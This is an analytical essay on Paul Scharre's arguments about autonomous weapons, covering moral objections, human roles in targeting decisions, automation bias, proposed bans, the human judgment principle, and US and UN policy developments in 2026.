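Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns also object to autonomous weapons on behalf of the person killed. Asaro told Scharre that human dignity requires a human to make the decision to kill. Heyns argued that programmers can't foresee every situation, so an algorithm can't properly consider the circumstances of a particular death. He thought this made the killing arbitrary and a violation of the right to life.

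Scharre calls this criticism "almost bizarre" from the viewpoint of a soldier on the battlefield. Armies have never owed their enemies a dignified death, and drowning in a sinking ship or burning in an explosion is not dignified. The victim is dead either way, and the family may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. The person who fires a cruise missile may have seen only coordinates. Scharre also asks whether it would really comfort a family to know that the killer was a human who hated their ethnic group.

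Some of this misses Heyns's objection, which is to how the decision to kill is made. A list of gruesome deaths doesn't answer it. A prisoner executed without a trial suffers a wrong that one executed after a fair trial does not, even though both die. The cruise missile example is a better reply. Soldiers who shell an enemy position don't consider the circumstances of each person there either, and the laws of war often allow it. If killing without individual consideration violates human dignity, so does much ordinary artillery fire. Scharre is right that the objection is largely a criticism of war itself.

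### Someone to bear the burden

Scharre accepts Asaro's related concern that killing will become amoral if nobody bears its moral burden. He explores this with a case from a small workshop in New York, where participants imagined an algorithm that could decide whether to keep a patient in a vegetative state on life support. It would weigh factors such as the chance of recovery, the cost of care and the effect on the family. It seemed useful for advising the family, but when the participants imagined connecting it directly to the life-support machine so that it could end the patient's life by itself, everyone recoiled.

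Scharre recoiled too, even though the algorithm might decide well and spare the family pain. He wants to know that someone has weighed the value of the patient's life, and he thinks the burden of deciding should be his if the patient were his relative. The comparison with war is imperfect because a family has a special duty to the patient that a soldier doesn't have to an enemy. But the case shows that making a good decision is different from having someone answer for it, and most people seem to want both.

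His other example comes from another patrol in Afghanistan. Scharre and two other Rangers, Nick and Johnny, were resting on a summit when a young man with a few goats came toward them and dropped out of sight. Scharre went to look and found him about 75 meters away, crouching with his back turned and possibly holding something. He was talking, perhaps into a radio. Scharre settled into a firing position and worked out where to aim. Then he realized the man was singing, to the goats or himself, and he relaxed and went back to his teammates.

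Scharre says this is the one moment from his four combat tours that keeps coming back to him. Software that could translate Pashto might have settled the question sooner, and an uncrewed weapon could have waited without risking anyone's life. He tells the story to describe the burden of holding a stranger's life in his hands, not to show that a machine would have fired.

Scharre's experience with the goat herder wasn't moral injury, the lasting harm of having done or seen something one believes is wrong, because nobody was hurt and he thinks he made the right call. The distinction matters because Scharre seems to hold up the trauma of killing as a virtue. Moral injury can lead to depression, addiction and suicide, and sparing soldiers from it would be a benefit. Scharre grants that there would probably be less suffering if machines bore the burden, but he argues that people are more than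 "happiness-maximizing agents" and that a society in which nobody lost sleep over killing would be morally worse. His experience suggests a less harsh version of this view, in which someone has to feel the seriousness of the decision without being damaged by it.

Delegating the decision to kill may also not spare soldiers moral injury. French doubts that letting AI decide which casualties to treat first would protect medics from moral injury, because they would still wonder whether they should have overruled it. Someone whose autonomous weapon killed a family might similarly wonder why he had launched it. Scharre's fear and the hoped-for benefit both assume that he would not question himself this way.

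Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote "Crimes of Dispassion", gives a slightly different account of the burden in her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and argues that it is a relationship between people in which the person using force has to treat those affected as humans rather than data points. She thinks work on "responsible AI" has focused too much on legal compliance, and wants people to ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future.

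Her account exposes a gap in Scharre's, although the history of a word can't establish what soldiers owe anyone. Scharre rejects the victim's claim to a human decision but says the killer should feel the weight of that decision. If he owed the goat herder nothing, it's hard to see why the decision should have weighed on him. He could answer that he owed the man care in deciding, whatever means he might have used to kill him, but that position is closer to Heyns's than he admits.

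### The only check?

Near the end of the chapter, Scharre makes a much stronger claim, that moral pain is "the only check on the worst horrors of war". He contrasts two generals who waged total war. Sherman later said he was tired and sick of war. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers that burned Japan's cities in 1945, said that killing Japanese people hadn't bothered him very much at the time. LeMay thought that a soldier who let the immorality of war bother him was not a good soldier.

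Scharre cites an estimate that American strategic bombing killed over 300,000 people in Japan. He also repeats a claim by Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, that firebombing killed 50 to 90 percent of the civilians in sixty-seven cities, which would be many times more. But LeMay's bombers could kill on a scale that Sherman's army couldn't, so the difference in deaths is weak evidence about their consciences. And Sherman's pain didn't stop his march. At most, the contrast shows that generals can feel very differently about similar strategies.

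Other things do restrain armies. French argues that war crimes are the exception in well-disciplined units and that better training could make them rarer. Fear of retaliation also restrains them. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but didn't use them against each other on the battlefield. Scharre's own example of restraint is partly political. In 1991, American aircraft bombed retreating Iraqi troops on a road later called the Highway of Death, and by his account the images led President George H. W. Bush to end the war early. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the television coverage was making it look like "slaughter for slaughter's sake".

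Scharre could count Bush's reaction as moral pain. But Bush hadn't dropped the bombs, and he could have seen the same pictures if autonomous weapons had dropped them. If moral pain includes anyone's distress, it can still act as a check on killing when machines choose the targets. If it includes only the distress of those who do the killing, then Bush's reaction was something else, and moral pain plainly isn't the only check.

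Scharre writes more carefully that "no human might feel troubled enough to stop it". This fear is reasonable when an autonomous weapon attacks far from any camera and its users never learn whom it hit. A military could reduce the danger by making the people who launch these weapons watch the results, as drone crews do, though some would then suffer the same trauma.

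## Human judgment as a rule for war

Scharre wants militaries to use automation where it makes force more precise, while people stay responsible for decisions to kill. Chapter 19 calls such teams of people and machines "centaur warfighters". The idea comes from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov set up contests in which each player worked with a computer, and Scharre writes that these teams played better than people or computers did alone. But the best chess programs now gain little from a human partner. Scharre expected this, so his case for keeping people in war can't depend on people always outperforming machines.

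In chapter 21, Scharre accuses supporters of full autonomy of confusing adding automation to a weapon with removing the human from it. The record of guided bombs, for example, supports adding automation but not removing the human, because people still chose the targets.

On this view, an autonomous weapon has to do better than soldiers who have the same technology. In the earlier invented example, soldiers wrongly killed 30 people and the machine 20. Suppose the same sensors and software advise the soldiers, who now wrongly kill 18. The machine is no longer more accurate, and the soldiers can still show mercy. But if they wrongly kill 25 because they overrule good advice, the machine is still more accurate. Scharre is right that comparing the machine with unaided soldiers is unfair, but nobody knows whether 18 or 25 is closer to what would happen. He also allows that full autonomy might be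 more humane in a few cases, such as a hostage rescue where soldiers can't communicate with the weapon.

### What the human is there to do

Scharre gives the human three roles. An "essential operator" does something the weapon can't work without, like keeping a laser pointed at the target. A "fail-safe" steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. A "moral agent" judges whether using force is appropriate at all.

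Scharre illustrates the human roles of essential operator, fail-safe and moral agent with an American air strike in Serbia in April 1999. The crew of an F-15E launched a bomb at the reported position of a mobile radar, and the weapons officer steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field. He was the essential operator because he steered the bomb, and the fail-safe because he noticed that the target was wrong. He acted as a moral agent when he decided that destroying the radar wasn't worth hitting a church. Scharre thinks the operator's role is the easiest to automate, because a GPS-guided bomb can steer itself while the crew can still abort the attack.

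The best-known human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983. A satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

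When Scharre retold this story on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in October 2025, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a modern language model might have reasoned just as well. Scharre said it might, but he doubted it would do so reliably, because nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks with which to train or test it. He would rather have an AI that looked for reasons why an alarm might be false and left the decision to a person.

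Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, so another officer with the same information might have reported one. His story is good evidence for having someone who can doubt the equipment, but weak evidence that people can be relied on to get it right. It also mainly illustrates the fail-safe role, since Petrov was deciding whether the missiles existed, not whether retaliating would be right.

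Centaur teams break down when there is no time to think or no way to communicate. Scharre accepts supervised autonomous weapons against salvos of incoming missiles, partly because navies have used them for decades without a catastrophe. Human approval of targets requires little bandwidth. A usable picture of a convoy takes up 12 kilobytes (96 kilobits), so a link carrying 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s modem, could send one every two seconds for someone to approve or refuse the target. If the enemy cuts the link completely, a weapon can still attack fixed targets that a human chose in advance. Moving targets are harder, and Scharre doubts that the military value of using full autonomy against them is worth the risk.

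### Four ways to restrain autonomous weapons

Scharre argues that countries hold back from using a weapon mainly because they fear others will use it on them. A treaty just gives them a line to agree on. For this restraint to hold, he says, the line has to be clear, the weapon has to seem horrible or useless enough that countries aren't tempted to use it, and they need a way to see whether others are cheating.

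Scharre thinks a ban on all fully autonomous weapons would probably fail because negotiators would have to separate them from the missiles and defensive guns that many countries already own. He thinks a ban could sensibly forbid robotic vehicles that patrol and attack by themselves but allow single-use weapons such as the Harpy. Even then, an armed drone with a human in control might need only a software patch to become fully autonomous, and he expects countries at war to make that change quickly. Nobody looking at a destroyed target could tell whether a person had chosen it.

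Scharre is more hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would draw a clearer line, because armies have no widely used weapons of this kind to exempt. The danger is also worse, since a soldier can climb out of a tank under attack from a faulty weapon but "can't stop being human". And he thinks militaries would give up little. A sentry gun loses perhaps half a second by waiting for a human, and armies with jammed communications would mostly be hunting radars, ships and missile launchers rather than people. Cheating would still be hard to detect, though factories mass-producing these weapons would be difficult to hide.

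Scharre's estimate of how useful autonomous weapons would be for targeting people now looks too low. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Each side in Ukraine jams the other's drones and uses its own to hunt individual soldiers, and Scharre largely discounted this combination. The attack gives armies a reason to want full autonomy, though it doesn't prove that full autonomy works better than a human pilot.

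The third option, non-binding "rules of the road", is meant to prevent robotic ships or aircraft from accidentally starting a war when two countries operate them close together in a crisis. The countries could agree that their robots should fire only if fired upon, and that any return fire should be limited. Scharre thinks such rules could be largely self-enforcing, because both sides benefit from them. He expects them to collapse once a war starts. That wouldn't matter much for their purpose of preventing war, but it means they wouldn't protect civilians during one.

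### The human judgment principle

Scharre's fourth option focuses on people instead of weapons. The laws of war don't say what part humans must play in decisions to use lethal force, and he suggests that they should. Because technology will keep changing, a rule about humans should last longer than a list of banned weapons.

Scharre bases this rule on the idea that the laws of war bind people. In the lecture covered by Stanford News, he said an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle is. A human therefore has to judge whether an attack is lawful and can't hand that duty to the weapon. The human needs specific information about the target, the weapon, the surroundings and the context of that particular attack. There must also be limits on when and where the weapon may operate, what it may attack and how.

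The limits are needed because a judgment can go out of date. Suppose a commander sends a weapon after a radar truck parked in an empty field. The attack is lawful at noon, but by two o'clock the truck may have parked beside a hospital. If the weapon is still searching, it is acting on a judgment that no longer applies. Distance causes a similar problem. A weapon that can search up to 5 kilometers from a point covers about 79 square kilometers. At 50 kilometers it covers about 7,900, and no commander can know an area a hundred times larger equally well.

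Scharre leaves open how much the human must know and how tight the limits should be. He compares the principle to proportionality, which sets no fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths but still gives people a standard to argue from. This fits poorly with his own first condition, because he criticizes "meaningful human control" as too vague for a ban and his principle is not much clearer. It could guide governments that want to obey the law but would do little to restrain others.

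The human judgment principle also doesn't fully solve the problem Scharre started with. It requires a human to decide whether an attack is lawful, but Scharre thinks killing the girl on the mountain would have been lawful but wrong. A commander could authorize a drone to attack anyone scouting for the enemy on one hillside for the next twenty minutes. He would know the place, the time and the weapon, and the drone could still kill her. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect her, but the human judgment principle would do so only if it required someone to look at each person before the weapon fired.

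Campaigners for a ban distrust any rule that permits some autonomous weapons, because they expect armies that have such weapons to stretch the rule. Steve Goose, one of the campaign's leaders, told Scharre that a full ban would create a stigma that would affect even countries that didn't sign. Scharre replies that stigma hasn't stopped dictators from using chemical weapons, and that a ban might disarm only the countries that obey it. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to his own principle, because a government that ignores a clear ban is unlikely to respect a vaguer standard.

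Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, and Kenneth Anderson would rather rely on the existing laws of war. Dunlap worries that a ban based on today's technology could rule out weapons that later prove more humane. Scharre's principle avoids this problem because it doesn't single out a technology, but it may not add much, since legal duties in war already fall on people under the Pentagon's law of war manual. Scharre's best answer is that governments broadly accept a human role but disagree about what it involves, and a common standard could narrow that disagreement.

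### When the human only approves

A rule requiring human judgment does little if the human approves whatever the machine suggests. People tend to trust automated systems too much and miss problems that the system hasn't flagged. Researchers call this automation bias. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

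He also describes an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst who had used AI misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake, which one of CNN's sources thought had almost started a war. How the analyst used the AI and how the error was found aren't public. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the information came from.

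The case involved no autonomous weapon, and people would have made every decision to use force. This makes the case a serious problem for Scharre's principle, because a commander could have had specific, detailed information about the ship that was entirely false. The principle would need to cover how people check information as well as how much they have.

Scharre says putting a human in the loop isn't enough without training, clear displays and a culture that expects operators to use their judgment. He blames the Patriot's friendly-fire deaths partly on uncritical trust in automation. His model is C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets and mortars. Its software tracks incoming rounds and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a human verifies each target and presses a button before the gun fires.

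Checking a building can take much longer than checking a rocket, which takes only a moment. According to Keating, US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Reviewing each target for an hour would have taken 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. A military that wants both that pace and real human judgment has to pay for enough staff.

Ramos, the Ranger whose mistaken order to fire left two of his own men wounded, also concludes that people should make the decision, using information from machines. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he argues that AI can't replace human judgment in close ground combat, however much data or computing power it has. His own mistake is better evidence for keeping a person responsible than for relying on human judgment. He told his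 commander immediately that the decision had been his, and nobody had to work out whether to blame him or the software.

### How his position has changed

Much of this argument predates the book. In a 2015 CNAS paper on meaningful human control, Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also called for proper testing and training. Scharre's 2016 CNAS paper on operational risk focused more on accidents. A flawed autonomous weapon can repeat the same mistake until someone regains control of it, and other copies may share the flaw. Chapter 19 combines the first paper's emphasis on human judgment with the second's emphasis on the human as a fail-safe.

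In an August 2018 interview, Scharre (2018) called it an open question how to turn human responsibility into specific engineering guidance. By 2021 he was less interested in labels such as "meaningful human control". In *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), he told Frank Sauer that the question was what role people should still have if robots could do anything we wanted. He also thought the military benefits of full autonomy were probably overstated, because people can very quickly confirm that something is a tank. He worried most about strategic risks, and he doubted that more treaties would change the behavior of governments already inclined to ignore the law.

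In the 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said autonomous weapons would be fine in some battlefield uses and predicted strong competitive pressure to remove humans in certain situations. He was firmest about keeping people in control of escalation and nuclear weapons, and wanted the nuclear powers to agree on the latter. He still thought humans should bear some moral responsibility for killing, but called this a harder argument because real people suffer for it. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the book also discusses escalation and accepts some autonomous weapons. But he now seems more insistent on human control over decisions that could start or widen a war than over each decision to fire.

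### Policy at the end of 2026

The Pentagon policy that Scharre's group drafted in 2012, Directive 3000.09, contains something like his principle. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. After the Pentagon updated the directive in 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version made clear what level of judgment was appropriate or who would decide.

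On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) raised concerns that a rushed revision could cut testing or limit human judgment. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on the latest push to organize it.

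Congress may write the human judgment requirement into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text doesn't specify what such judgment would involve. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could matter more for cases like Minab, where much of the failure came from a bad target list made before anyone fired.

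At the United Nations, countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. Scharre wrote in 2018 that a ban would almost certainly not pass there. On November 21, 2026, the convention's review conference failed to authorize treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says Russia wouldn't accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

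Scharre was less accurate about Washington's allies. He told Sauer in 2021 that he didn't see other NATO countries supporting a treaty, but Belgium was one of seven countries leading the push for one in Geneva. The conference instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an "instrument", and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding.
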